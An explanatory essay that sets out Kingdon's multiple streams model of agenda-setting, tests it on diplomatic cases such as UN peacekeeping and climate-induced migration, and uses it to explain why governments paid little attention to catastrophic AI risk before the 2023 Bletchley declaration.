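# Kingdon's multiple streams model and the arrival of catastrophic AI risk in diplomacy

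## What does Kingdon's model say about how issues reach governments?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes deaths or a loss of human control on a global scale, up to human extinction. The broader term "AI risk" also covers bias, privacy and jobs. The British mathematician I. J. Good raised a version of the worry in 1965, and research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge were working on it by the mid-2010s. Governments did not take it up together until November 2023, when more than two dozen, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems. The puzzle is why they did so then, decades after Good's warning.

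One of the accounts of agenda-setting that political scientists use most is John Kingdon's. Kingdon, of the University of Michigan, published it in 1984 in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, and scholars now call it the multiple streams model, framework or approach. It describes three processes that run side by side in and around a government: people come to see certain conditions as problems, specialists work up possible solutions, and elections, public mood and organised interests make officials more or less willing to act. An issue moves up the agenda when somebody joins a problem, a solution and a favourable political moment during a brief opening. The model explains how issues get attention, which can be out of proportion to how serious they are, so a reader can use it without taking any view on how dangerous AI is.

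Kingdon's book is widely cited, but often by researchers who don't apply its model. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis report in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that it has been cited over 30,000 times. They also collected 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cite the book or later summaries of the model, and found that only 334 set out to apply it, to cases in 66 countries. Policy researchers still start from Kingdon's work. In *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, a Brookings Institution report, Signé (2026) begins with the premise that policymakers face more problems than they have attention for, and asks why governments never adopt some of the policies that do reach their agendas.

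### Interviews and a garbage can

Kingdon relied mostly on interviews. Kingdon (2011), in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies, 1976, 1977, 1978, 1979 [United States]*, the public archive of his data, documents 247 interviews, some of them with the same people, in four waves over the summers of 1976 to 1979. His respondents worked on health or transport policy in Congress and the federal agencies, or as lobbyists, journalists, academics and consultants. In 1978 he telephoned those he had already met in Washington, and in 1979 he spoke only to people he had interviewed before, which let him compare how often a subject came up from one year to the next.

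Kingdon did not tape his interviews, because he thought people used to reporters were less candid in front of a microphone. He wrote up his notes right after each one, and two coders then rated how much weight the respondent had given to each actor and problem. Nearly all the book's analysis uses a strict version of those ratings, which counts a factor as important only if the respondent raised it unprompted. Kingdon supplemented the interviews with 23 case studies, congressional hearing records and opinion data.

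Kingdon's interviews are good evidence of how insiders experienced the process, but much weaker evidence of how often particular events occur. The respondents were not a random sample. They all came from health or transport policy in Washington, and the interviews covered only one change of president, from Gerald Ford to Jimmy Carter. Kingdon thought the theory might apply well beyond these two fields, but his data could not test that.

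Kingdon's model takes its basic structure from a paper about universities, *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972). The paper describes "organised anarchies", whose members have inconsistent or ill-defined goals, do not understand their organisation's procedures and get by on trial and error, and drift in and out of decisions as other demands on their time allow. Cohen, March and Olsen compared each occasion for a decision to a garbage can into which people dump problems and solutions as they produce them, so the outcome depends heavily on what else is in the can. They followed four streams: problems, solutions, participants and "choice opportunities", which are occasions when an organisation has to produce a decision, such as signing a contract or filling a post. They treated each stream as arriving on its own schedule, but acknowledged that the streams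 were not completely independent.

To see what followed from these assumptions, they wrote a computer simulation with ten decision-makers, ten choices and twenty problems over twenty time periods. In each period, every decision-maker puts energy into the choice closest to completion among those open to them, and every problem attaches to a choice by the same rule. A choice is made once the energy spent on it covers the demands of all the problems attached to it. They ran 324 variations, changing the workload, the rules on who could take part in what, the spread of energy among decision-makers and the order of arrivals.

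Under the heaviest workload, the simulated organisation had exactly enough energy in total to solve every problem, and under the lightest it had three times that much. Averaged over all the runs, it made nine of its ten choices but left 12.3 of its twenty problems unsolved, because the energy, problems and decisions often failed to coincide. It made many choices before any problem had reached them, or after the problems had moved to other choices. The simulation shows that an organisation can stay busy and keep making decisions for a long time while problems it has the capacity to solve go unsolved. It cannot show that real governments work this way, since its rules generate the result.

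Kingdon kept the earlier model's idea of separate arrivals but changed most of the rest. He cut the streams to three, made politics one of them, and spread the participants across all three. He also gave a central place to people who deliberately bring problems and solutions together, a role absent from the simulation. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that Kingdon was rejecting the textbook sequence in which a policymaker identifies a problem, civil servants draw up options, and the policymaker picks the best one. In Kingdon's account, those steps can happen in any order. Often the solution has to exist first, because attention tends to move on before anyone can design one.

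### Problems, policies and politics

**The problem stream** is the process by which conditions come to be seen as problems requiring action. Many bad conditions are never seen this way. Kingdon identified three ways a condition comes to officials' attention. Indicators are routine measurements, such as unemployment figures or accident rates, that attract notice when they change. A focusing event is a sudden, visible and usually harmful occurrence, such as a flood or a financial crisis. Feedback is information about how existing policies are working, whether from formal evaluations or complaints from officials. Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in their guide to testing the model, *From policy theory to application*, also count some milder focusing events, including a politician's own illness and Knut, a polar bear born in the Berlin Zoo who became a symbol of global warming.

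None of these routes works by itself, because people have to interpret what they see. Cairney and Zahariadis give the example of tobacco, which people in policy debates over five decades have treated as a source of jobs and tax revenue, as a legal product that harms those who choose it, and as a public health epidemic. Each interpretation points to a different response, or to none. Kingdon similarly observed that on a crowded agenda, even a major focusing event may not hold attention unless it reinforces a problem "already in the back of people's minds". Herweg and colleagues therefore consider the problem stream ready only when an indicator, event or feedback has caught policymakers' attention and somebody has persuaded them to see the condition as a problem.

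**The policy stream** is the process by which specialists develop, criticise and select possible solutions. *Garbage Can*, a University of Utah page of extracts from Kingdon's 1984 book, describes a community of researchers, congressional staff, budget officials, academics and interest-group analysts who try out ideas on each other over lunch, in papers and at hearings. Kingdon compared these ideas to molecules in the "primeval soup" from which life arose, because they float about, collide and combine, and most of them fade. Much of the work is what he called softening up, in which people put forward a proposal, amend it in response to the reaction, and put it forward again until officials and fellow specialists find it familiar, which often takes years.

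In Kingdon's model, proposals last if they pass several tests. Specialists must believe the proposal would work if carried out (technical feasibility), and it must fit what members of the policy community think is right or proper for a government to do (value acceptability). Its anticipated cost must be tolerable, which often leaves a slimmed-down version of the original idea. Kingdon also asked whether the public, or the part of it that matters, would accept the proposal, and whether elected politicians were likely to be receptive. Herweg and colleagues consider the policy stream ready once at least one proposal meets the criteria. That proposal may not be the one that would do most about the problem.

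**The politics stream** covers public mood, organised interests, elections and changes of leadership. Kingdon used "mood" to mean a sense that many people across the country are thinking along common lines. Its effect depends on how politicians read it, and they can misread it. Herweg and colleagues cite Zohlnhöfer's study of German labour-market reform, in which key actors misjudged the national mood. When interest groups disagree, an issue's prospects similarly depend on where officials believe the balance of support lies. Turnover is often the strongest force, since a new government or legislature may welcome issues that the old one refused to consider.

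Herweg and colleagues give most weight to government and parliament, but they do not require a majority in favour at this stage. They call the politics stream ready when one well-placed politician, such as the responsible minister, backs the proposal and is willing to build a majority for it later.

### How separate are the streams?

Kingdon treated the streams as largely independent, and much of the model's account of timing depends on this. Mucciaroni explains the reasoning in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*. Different people and forces govern each stream, and each moves at its own pace. Problems worsen or ease with events in the world, whether or not anyone has a remedy. Experts pursue their ideas over many years and do not necessarily react to the latest crisis. Elections and budgets follow the calendar. If nothing synchronises the three streams, it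 is partly luck when all of them are favourable at once.

Mucciaroni doubts that the streams are so separate. Experts who want results shape their proposals to suit politicians' goals from the start. Problems also prompt political action, as when fuel prices rose sharply in the mid-1970s and businesses that shipped goods by truck joined liberal consumer groups to press for trucking deregulation. Many solutions are first proposed to solve a specific problem. Treasury experts originally proposed closing American tax loopholes to make the income tax fairer, and fairness remained a leading argument for the reform even after others had added further aims. Mucciaroni suggests that the issues that reach the agenda may be precisely those where advocates had been linking the streams all along.

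Kingdon allowed for "hints of connection" between the streams, but one of the model's own findings suggests a stronger one. According to Cairney and Zahariadis, attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution already exists. If so, the problem stream depends on the policy stream well before anyone joins them. It seems safest to treat the streams' independence as a first approximation that helps explain why long waits are normal but needs checking in each case.

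### Agendas, windows and the people who wait for them

Kingdon distinguished between two agendas. The governmental agenda is the set of issues that officials are paying serious attention to at a given time, and the decision agenda is the shorter set that they are about to decide on. He thought that a pressing problem or a political change could put a subject on the governmental agenda without a worked-out solution, but that the subject was unlikely to reach the decision agenda, or stay there, unless all three elements came together.

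A policy window is a short period in which an issue can move onto an agenda. Windows open in the problem stream or the politics stream. A problem window opens when policymakers think a worsening indicator, a failure exposed by feedback or a focusing event is important enough to deal with. Herweg and colleagues tie that importance to re-election. Their example is Gerhard Schröder, who became German chancellor after promising to cut unemployment to a specific number. His government took the issue up only half a year before the next election, when inaction had begun to look like a threat to its survival in office. A political window opens when the government or parliament changes hands, a minister is replaced or the national mood shifts. In this account, interest groups do not open windows, because they mostly block or amend what is already under discussion.

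Windows soon close, often because attention moves to something else, and many close without any result. Herweg and colleagues cite Zahariadis's study of the privatisation of British Rail, which came in 1993. He examined six earlier windows between 1974 and 1992, four in the political stream and two in the problem stream.

Someone has to use the opening by joining a problem, a solution and a political opportunity into one package, which Kingdon called coupling. He called those who do this policy entrepreneurs, people or organisations that invest time, reputation or money in a favoured solution. They may be inside or outside government, so researchers identify them by what they do. Herweg and colleagues give the example of Ken Livingstone, who as Mayor of London promoted a charge for driving into the city centre and staked his re-election on making it work. Persistence, good connections, a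 claim to be heard and negotiating skill all help an entrepreneur. Entrepreneurs often frame the problem so that their solution fits it, use symbols, or use "salami tactics", which means pushing through a large change in small steps.

Most of the work of getting an issue to governments is preparation. Crossley (2022), in *The opening of a policy window*, quotes a policy analyst from Kingdon's interviews who said that advocates are "like surfers waiting for the big wave" and will miss it if they aren't ready to paddle when it comes.

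Coupling can start with a problem or with a solution. After a train crash, for example, ministers feel they must respond, and officials search for a safety measure that they can announce within weeks. At other times, people who already have a solution look for a problem to attach it to. Cohen and colleagues remarked that a solution is "somebody's product". Their example was the computer, which nobody invents on discovering that the payroll is slow. Instead, people with computers to sell look for uses for them. Kingdon's own example was urban mass transit. Its advocates presented it first as a remedy for traffic congestion, then as a remedy for air pollution, and later as a way to save energy, while the buses and trains stayed much the same.

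When a shock opens a policy window, officials want an answer to that particular problem, and a proposal that is ready and roughly suitable has an advantage. When a new government opens the window, the politicians often arrive with a programme, and policy entrepreneurs look for problems that would justify it. In both cases the match between problem and proposal may be loose, because the people making it choose from what is available at the time.

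### An invented example

Scholars disagree about how strictly to read the model. Mucciaroni's reading is stricter and easier to quantify. It treats all three streams as necessary, so an issue reaches the agenda only if there is a recognised problem, an available solution and a political opportunity. Herweg and colleagues prefer to say that a change in the agenda becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready and an entrepreneur is pushing for it.

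Suppose, with invented figures, that a few engineers in an imaginary country worry about ageing dams. Officials regard the dams as a problem in 10% of months, the engineers have an inspection scheme that passes the survival tests in 20%, and a minister is willing to take the matter on in 25%. If these conditions are independent, all three coincide in an average of one month in 200 (0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.005), or about once in seventeen years, although none of them is especially rare.

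Then a dam bursts in a neighbouring country. Every official now sees the problem, and political readiness doubles to 50%. The engineers' scheme is still 20% ready, so the chance becomes 1 × 0.20 × 0.50, or one month in ten. The table shows some variations.

| Situation (invented) | Problem | Solution | Politics | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary months | 10% | 20% | 25% | once in 200 months |
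| Ordinary months, solution better prepared | 10% | 40% | 25% | once in 100 months |
| After the dam burst | 100% | 20% | 50% | once in 10 months |
| After the burst, solution better prepared | 100% | 40% | 50% | once in 5 months |
| After the burst, no solution | 100% | 0% | 50% | never |

The shock makes a coincidence twenty times as frequent. The problem stream contributes a factor of ten and politics a factor of two. Better preparation doubles the frequency both before and after the burst, but this adds half a percentage point to the monthly chance in ordinary months and ten points after the burst. The engineers' work therefore has almost all of its effect during a crisis, but they have to do it beforehand because softening up takes years.

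Short windows make this harder. If the alarm lasts four months and we treat each month as a separate draw, the chance of having everything in place in at least one month is about 34% with the original scheme and 59% with the better one. These figures are too high, because a proposal that is unready in May is usually still unready in June.

The multiplication is valid only if the streams are independent, and the dam burst already partly violates that assumption, since a single event moves officials and ministers together. Suppose there is no burst and the ordinary percentages never change, but officials see a problem only in months when the scheme and the minister are both ready, perhaps because the engineers and the minister have been trying together to persuade the officials. All three then coincide in 10% of months, the same share that the shock produced, but for a different reason. An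 observer who saw only the month when the scheme went through could not tell which cause was responsible. The observer would also need to see the months when a window opened and nothing came of it, and Herweg and colleagues complain that few studies of the model have looked at those.

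## Can a model of Washington politics be applied to diplomacy?

Kingdon's model comes from American politics, where one president, one Congress and one electorate set most of the political timetable. In diplomacy, nearly two hundred governments bargain without a shared president, legislature or electorate, and much of what they agree has no legal force. Researchers have adapted the model to the European Union several times, but Jakobsson (2021), in *How Climate-Induced Migration Entered the UN Policy Agenda in 2007–2010*, found that global applications were still rare. Laurens (2023), in *Institutional adaptation in slow motion zooming in on desertification governance*, has since applied it to the UN desertification convention.

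There is some reason to expect the model to fit diplomacy well. Lipson (2004), in *A Garbage Can Model of UN Peacekeeping*, argues that the United Nations is an organised anarchy of the kind the garbage can model describes, more so than most bureaucracies. Its member states want different things, the elected members of the Security Council rotate, and even senior staff struggle with the rules. Lipson cites Marrack Goulding, a UN under-secretary-general whose colleagues kept blocking his proposals by citing obscure regulations. Goulding asked many times for a day's briefing on UN procedures and never got one. A friend who had run the administration later implied that its staff had not wanted him to know them.

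### What stands in for each part

The problem stream needs the least adjustment, since disasters and statistics draw attention in diplomacy as they do in domestic politics. But the same condition may be treated as a different problem. In Jakobsson's example, a national government might treat education as a matter of teacher qualifications or taxation, while the UN might treat it as a matter of equality and human rights. Conditions that cross borders, such as pandemics, are also more likely to count as international problems than local ones, such as bad roads.

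In the policy stream, the specialists are more scattered. Stone (2019), in *Transnational Policy Entrepreneurs and the Cultivation of Influence*, describes a community whose members change constantly and meet at conferences and at headquarters in cities such as Geneva, Paris and Washington. She argues that the policy entrepreneur here is usually best understood as an organisation, because an organisation can keep a campaign going for years and in several places. Her main case is the International Crisis Group, a non-governmental body that does field research on wars and lobbies governments to prevent or end them. It works largely as an insider because so many of its senior people are former politicians and diplomats.

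The solutions also differ, because international bodies can seldom legislate. Specialists instead propose soft law, meaning declarations, voluntary frameworks and other commitments that do not legally bind the states that make them. This changes Kingdon's tests for whether a proposal survives. A non-binding text is easy to accept, but it has to suit governments with very different political systems. *Multiple streams theory* (Alshoubaki and Harris, 2021) examines the Global Compact for Migration, which imposed no legal obligations and no direct costs. In December 2018, 152 states voted for it, five voted against and twelve abstained. Any one of the five opposing states could have blocked it in a forum that works by consensus.

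The politics stream needs the most adapting. Jakobsson replaces Kingdon's national mood with a "public mood", meaning the values, standards and issues against which publics, policymakers and organisations judge anything new. Stone writes of "global opinion" and admits that it is even harder to pin down than a national mood. It is easy to reason in a circle by deciding that the mood was favourable once an issue has got through. It is safer to separate the mood among governments, which shows in speeches, votes and willingness to pay, from the mood among publics, which shows in polls, and to assess both before looking at the outcome.

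Turnover matters in diplomacy too, although no single election replaces all the world's leaders at once. A new national government brings its aims to every forum it sits in, and a new head of an international organisation can redirect its staff and speak to governments with some authority.

Diplomacy also has a calendar. Stone treats G20 meetings and UN conferences as the main visible form of the politics stream. The G7 and the G20 pass the chair to a different member each year, and the chair has a large say in what the leaders discuss. A government that cares about an issue may therefore get one good chance to raise it and then wait years for another.

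Manulak (2022), in *Change in Global Environmental Politics*, shows how much dates can matter. Governments concluded more than a third of the UN's global environmental treaties in two two-year periods, one in the early 1970s and one in the early 1990s. The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro drew 178 countries and led to conventions on climate, biodiversity and desertification. Governments held it that year mainly because it was twenty years since the UN's first big environmental conference, in Stockholm; no disaster or discovery just beforehand explains the timing. Manulak argues that reforming an international institution takes a great deal of preparation, which is wasted unless other governments prepare at the same time, so governments wait for a date conspicuous enough that each can expect the others to be ready.

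Kingdon allowed for predictable windows, such as budget deadlines, but they seem to matter more in diplomacy. An anniversary or the annual G20 summit may explain why governments acted in June and not in March, but not why they chose one subject over another, since the date is equally available to every issue.

Alshoubaki and Harris went further than these adjustments. They replaced the politics stream with a "regime stream", meaning the institutions and norms within which states make international policy, and replaced policy entrepreneurs with partnerships. Because institutions change slowly, this makes the model worse at its main purpose, explaining why an issue rose in one year and not another. The new version also assumes that states' interests are compatible, so it does not obviously account for the five governments that voted against the compact.

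### How national and international agendas feed each other

Governments take part in national and international politics at once, so attention at one level can spread to the other. Rietig (2021), in *Multilevel reinforcing dynamics*, built this into the model by tracing the links between European and global climate policy. In her account, the EU promoted renewable energy partly to secure its energy supply and partly to lead the world on climate, and its policies influenced the international agenda. Global commitments then became an argument for stronger European measures, from the 2009 Renewable Energy Directive to the European Green Deal proposed in 2019. The European policies also helped bring about the 2015 Paris Agreement, which gave other countries a reason to pass climate laws. An issue can therefore survive a setback at one level because work continues at another.

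Rietig expects this only under certain conditions, which *Explaining Transformative Change in ASEAN and EU Climate Policy* (Bal, Coen and colleagues, 2023) summarises. The levels have to depend on each other. People have to recognise that a problem at one level needs a solution from another, or that a ready-made policy needs a problem from elsewhere to give it momentum. It must also be unclear enough who is in charge that entrepreneurs can go "venue shopping", taking their proposal to whichever forum is open to it.

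The influence can also discourage action. *Explaining transformative change in EU climate policy*, an article based on documents and 15 interviews, describes what happened after the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009. The EU had offered to deepen its planned emissions cut for 2020 from 20% to 30% if other countries made comparable efforts. The summit produced only a non-binding accord, which opponents of the deeper cut could cite. The European Commission tried to raise the target anyway in early 2010 but soon gave in to member states and business groups. Germany's economy minister said that after Copenhagen "we must give ourselves a bit more time".

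After the Paris Agreement the influence ran the other way. In 2018 a UN scientific report on 1.5°C of warming gave the Commission an occasion to propose a climate-neutral Europe by 2050. The Commission later put that goal into a climate law, an idea that several member states had already tried at home. Ursula von der Leyen, who became its president in 2019 after a disputed nomination, badly needed a strong programme and adopted this one. The article concludes that international events can open a policy window at a lower level of government, but someone with authority at that level has to use it. It is harder to say how much of the earlier stall was due to Copenhagen, because the financial crisis was pushing climate down the European agenda in the same years. The summit also had some positive effects. Rietig (2014), in *Reinforcement of multilevel governance dynamics*, credits later progress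 in the UN talks to lessons that states drew from it.

The EU is also an unusual case. Bal and colleagues compared it with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and found that links between levels had sped up climate policy in Europe at several points but had achieved little in Southeast Asia, where alliances of politicians and businesses blocked domestic change and outsiders had little access to policymaking. The European Commission can propose legislation on its own initiative. Neither ASEAN's central institutions nor the UN has a comparable power. In diplomacy, attention is therefore most likely to spread between levels when a government or organisation is active at both and wants it to spread.

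### Peacekeeping: an old solution for a new problem

Lipson studies the surge in UN peacekeeping after the Cold War. The Security Council authorised 27 missions between 1988 and 1995, compared with 13 in the previous 40 years. In 1988 the UN had fewer than 10,000 troops in the field, in five missions that cost about $230 million a year. At the peak in 1994 it had 77,783 personnel at an annual cost of $3.6 billion.

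The work also changed. Traditional peacekeepers monitored a truce, usually between states, with the consent of both sides, and used force only in self-defence. Many of the new missions went into civil wars, where they monitored elections, disarmed fighters, delivered relief and sometimes used force to impose peace.

The end of the Cold War is the usual explanation for the use of peacekeeping in civil wars. Lipson agrees that it made the change possible, but he points out that governments could also have done nothing or sent armies. Until shortly before, they had thought peacekeeping unsuitable for civil wars. In a conference paper whose published version appeared in 2007, he argues that peacekeeping was available and advocates attached it to the new problem while the policy window was open.

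Much of the supposedly new approach had a long history. The League of Nations took on governing roles in Danzig and the Saar after the First World War. The UN attempted something similar in the Congo and West Irian in the 1960s, and governments had since treated both as mistakes to avoid. The most useful precedent was Namibia. In 1978 the Security Council endorsed a plan for a mission to oversee the territory's independence from South Africa. Cold War politics and the conflict in neighbouring Angola delayed it for over a decade, but planning continued, and when the mission deployed in 1989 it was the best-prepared the UN had ever sent. Later missions copied its large civilian component.

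The problem stream contained civil wars. When the Cold War ended, these wars drew more attention, especially in the former Yugoslavia, and politicians had a greater need to be seen responding. Lipson rejects the common belief that ethnic conflicts multiplied dramatically at that time.

Lipson divided the politics stream into relations among states at the UN, politics inside those states, and the UN's own internal politics. Conditions in all three became favourable within a few years. The five permanent members of the Security Council began to cooperate. Mikhail Gorbachev's government went from obstructing peacekeeping to promoting it, and American hostility to the UN declined. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, who became Secretary-General in 1992, argued for a much larger UN role in the report *An Agenda for Peace*.

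The enthusiasm faded in the mid-1990s, when failures in Somalia, Bosnia and Rwanda led the UN to pull back. Boutros-Ghali issued a more cautious supplement to his report in 1995. Peacekeeping revived by the end of the decade, with new missions in places such as Kosovo, East Timor and Sierra Leone.

Lipson had to loosen the model in several places. He could not decide whether the end of the Cold War was a problem window or a political window and concluded that it was both. He treated the streams as loosely connected rather than independent. There was no single entrepreneur, and there was no single decision to explain because practice changed one mission at a time. Of twelve early missions that the researcher William Durch had sorted by origin, two began as Security Council initiatives and ten came from mediated peace settlements that included a request for UN help.

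Durch's count weakens Lipson's argument somewhat. If most of the missions began with such requests, the match between problem and solution looks less accidental than it would be in the garbage can model. Lipson calls his study a plausibility probe, and he did not trace the missions individually or test the rival explanation that the United States was handing the UN conflicts it wanted to avoid. His stronger point is that even a shock as large as the end of the Cold War did not determine how governments would respond, and that much of what they then did came from older plans.

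### Climate-induced migration: a paragraph after 25 years

In 1985 a report for the UN Environment Programme introduced the term "environmental refugees". For the next two decades the subject was discussed mostly by specialists, who disagreed about whether climate change would displace people on a large scale. It quickly gained prominence in 2007. In late 2010 governments at the UN climate negotiations in Cancún, Mexico, included a paragraph on it in the Cancún Adaptation Framework, which invites them to improve "understanding, coordination and cooperation" on displacement, migration and planned relocation linked to climate change. To find out why this happened when it did, Jakobsson interviewed 23 practitioners and five academics between 2016 and 2021, 16 of whom had been directly involved.

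Her interviewees pointed to several changes in the problem stream. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 had drawn aid organisations' attention to people displaced by disasters. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, named migration as one of the most important consequences of warming. Other reports that year warned of uncontrolled migration and threats to international security.

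In the politics stream, interest in climate change in general was growing. Interviewees mentioned Al Gore's 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth* and Barack Obama taking office in 2009. António Guterres, who then led the UN refugee agency, took up the subject partly because the film had impressed him and partly to protect his agency's standing against a rival, the International Organization for Migration.

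The advocates were mostly humanitarian organisations, and in 2008 several of them formed a joint group on migration and displacement. One of its founders recalled that at the time "polar bears were the face of climate change, not people". They lobbied delegates, organised side events and supplied evidence. Because they knew that governments were about to negotiate a framework on adaptation, meaning adjustment to the effects of climate change, they presented migration as an adaptation issue.

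Jakobsson's most interesting finding is that predictions of millions of refugees arriving in rich countries made politicians listen, but a different description of the problem got into the text. The humanitarian organisations disliked those predictions and argued from the needs of displaced people, which suited the adaptation talks much better.

The Cancún paragraph committed nobody to anything substantial, but others built on it. In 2011 states and organisations set up the Nansen Initiative, a consultative platform. In 2015 the Paris climate conference asked a task force on displacement to recommend ways to prevent and reduce it. Ideas and wording from both later appeared in the Global Compact for Migration. When Jakobsson published her study in 2021, there was still no comprehensive international plan.

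She changed the model's central concept. Kingdon's window can open and close without anyone using it, whereas she defines a window as a period in which all three streams are favourable and advocates make use of it. The one she studied lasted about three years. Her definition makes it difficult to describe a window that opened and led nowhere, though she partly makes up for this by asking why the issue had not risen earlier. By 1998, when Hurricane Mitch displaced thousands of people in Central America, at least one prominent academic had already described environmental refugees as a source of conflict. But interest in climate change was still weak, and the advocates were few and uncoordinated.

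The interviews are also limited as evidence, because people were recalling events from at least six years before and many were describing a campaign they had won. Jakobsson sorted their answers into the model's categories, which made her likely to find something in every stream. Her account of how the advocates worked is more reliable than her claim that the issue would probably have stalled without all of these conditions.

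### Signs that an issue has reached the agenda

Testing the model on another diplomatic issue depends on signs of attention that an outsider can observe. The table lists four useful ones, each requiring more of governments than the one above it.

| Sign | What governments have to give | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passing mention | A sentence in a speech or statement | The head of the UN climate secretariat warning reporters about migration in April 2007 |
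| Dedicated agenda item | Meeting time and prepared positions | The Security Council's debate on climate security in 2007 |
| Joint decision or declaration | Agreement on wording | The Cancún paragraph on migration in 2010 |
| Standing body with staff and money | People and funds, year after year | The Global Environment Facility, which governments strengthened after the 1992 Earth Summit |

A passing mention is weak evidence that an issue is on the governmental agenda, because leaders mention many things. A dedicated item shows that it is, at least in that forum. A joint text shows that governments decided something, even if only how to describe the problem. A standing body can keep an issue on the agenda when ministers change, but it can also outlast their interest. The UN kept its peacekeeping department through the retreat from peacekeeping in the mid-1990s, so budgets and new decisions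 are also worth checking.

Jakobsson counts a declaration as an outcome, even though governments can sign one for show, because Kingdon set out to explain how subjects become issues, not how authorities settle them. Binding decisions are also much rarer in diplomacy than in national politics, so a researcher who insisted on them would have little to study. She also argues that a declaration can be a starting point for later work, as the Cancún paragraph was, though this is easier to see afterwards. A new declaration is good evidence that governments paid attention, but it is little help in predicting whether they will act.

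Attention to catastrophic AI risk has to be counted separately from attention to AI in general. Governments began negotiating about climate change in the early 1990s, but counting those meetings as attention to climate-induced migration would date that issue's arrival about fifteen years too early. Similarly, a summit may discuss AI because of jobs, privacy, bias or economic competition without anyone raising extinction or a loss of human control. A speech or text should count only if it refers to harm on the scale of extinction or to people losing control of AI systems. The word "safety" isn't enough, because it also covers ordinary product faults.

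Where the reference appears also matters. Fear of mass migration helped bring the subject to politicians' attention, but the paragraph they agreed in Cancún was about cooperation and adaptation. Fear of catastrophe could likewise bring governments to a meeting on AI that ends in a declaration about something else, and counting references only in final texts would miss the role that fear played.

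## Why did the three streams stay apart on catastrophic AI risk before 2023?

Before 2023, governments wrote very little about catastrophic AI risk. *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) reports that a search of the UN Digital Library, the organisation's document archive, found 97 mentions of threats to human civilisation or humanity's survival. Nuclear war accounted for 67 of these (69%). The other 30 covered all remaining threats, including AI, synthetic biology, supervolcanoes and existential risk as a general category.

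A count like this depends on vocabulary, so it can miss a delegate who warned of uncontrollable machines in other words. It also covers only what people at the UN put on paper. Boyd and Wilson conclude that the attention was inadequate, which requires a judgment about how dangerous the neglected threats are. A question about timing doesn't require that judgment, and 97 mentions of any existential threat is very few for such a large archive.

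*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff 2023), the other study, applied Kingdon's model directly to AI policy. It covered 63 of the 66 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the US government listed on its AI website as "key strategic documents", leaving out one duplicate and two that barely discussed AI. The 63 documents ran to about 2,300 pages and included strategies, budgets, technical reports and international agreements. Schiff coded them paragraph by paragraph, recording the problems, solutions and events they cited. He sorted the events into "traditional" ones, such as technical advances, military competition and adoption by industry, and "transformative" ones, which were protests, scandals and disasters. Nearly 96% of the focusing events were traditional. Forty documents cited at least one traditional event, and only ten cited a transformative one.

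The 96% figure is easy to misread because Schiff put "expert concerns" in the traditional group, so a warning from a famous scientist would have raised it. His more relevant finding is that warnings like those of the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk were "hardly present" in the government's documents. In January 2015 the two men had joined dozens of AI experts in an open letter calling for research on keeping AI safe and under control, and the press had covered their fears at length.

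Schiff's study has some weaknesses as evidence here. One person did all the coding. Nearly all the documents came from the executive branch, so they leave out lobbying and congressional hearings, and the government itself chose the list. The study also had no category for catastrophic risk, because Schiff wanted to know whether ethics had displaced economic growth as the aim of AI policy. The nearest categories were "safety" and "value alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values. Even so, if American officials had been paying serious attention to the risk, their own selection of key documents would probably show more sign of it.

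Together, the two studies cover the main global forum and the country with most of the leading AI companies, and they are reasonable evidence that the issue was not on the governmental agenda in either place. Neither study covers China or the European Union.

### No harm to point to

In Kingdon's model, problems reach officials' attention through indicators, focusing events or feedback on existing policies. Only the first two were available for catastrophic AI risk, because no government had a policy on it that could fail.

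In 2016 the White House ran five public workshops on AI, and officials asked researchers what indicators would show that General AI was getting close, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports their answers. Some researchers would watch for a system that could handle broad, loosely defined work, such as a robot as good as a person at routine housework. Others would watch for a single method that replaced several separate ones. A third group named technical hurdles, most often transfer learning, which means applying what a system has learned in one area to a new one. A ministry could not publish any of these as a yearly figure, as it does with unemployment.

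Forecasts were a weak basis for action. The officials cited a review of 95 predictions from 1950 to 2012, most of which had General AI arriving within twenty years, and a broader review in which technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips. Their best figure came from a survey in which half of AI researchers thought General AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. The council thought such surveys worth repeating to see whether expert opinion was moving. But if the expected date is always about twenty years away, officials have no particular reason to act this year.

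There had been no disaster either. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), funded by Finland's foreign ministry, observes that international action often depends on a traumatic shared event. It suggests that the Second World War may have made the Geneva Conventions' attention to civilians possible. It adds that for threats to humanity's survival, an event that made the urgency clear "might well come too late". This is awkward for Kingdon's model, which gives a large role to focusing events, because the worst outcomes would leave nobody to respond to them.

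Lesser events did happen, but people took them as signs of other problems. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Perry and Uuk (2019), whose essay *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* applied theories of policymaking to catastrophic AI risk, call this a "Sputnik moment" that set off much discussion, especially in China. But Sputnik made Americans afraid of falling behind, and governments likewise took AlphaGo's victory as a reason to invest more in AI, which didn't help the case for addressing catastrophic risk. There were also real harms, such as crashes of self-driving cars and wrongful arrests linked to faulty facial recognition. People saw these as problems of ordinary product safety and bias, and Schiff found that few of them appeared in American policy documents anyway.

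Perry and Uuk wondered whether advocates could make more use of such failures, for example by expanding a catalogue begun by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They also saw that this might produce stigma or bad policy. Moreover, a long list of small accidents doesn't obviously show a risk of extinction. Somebody would have to argue that the same causes would operate in a much more capable system.

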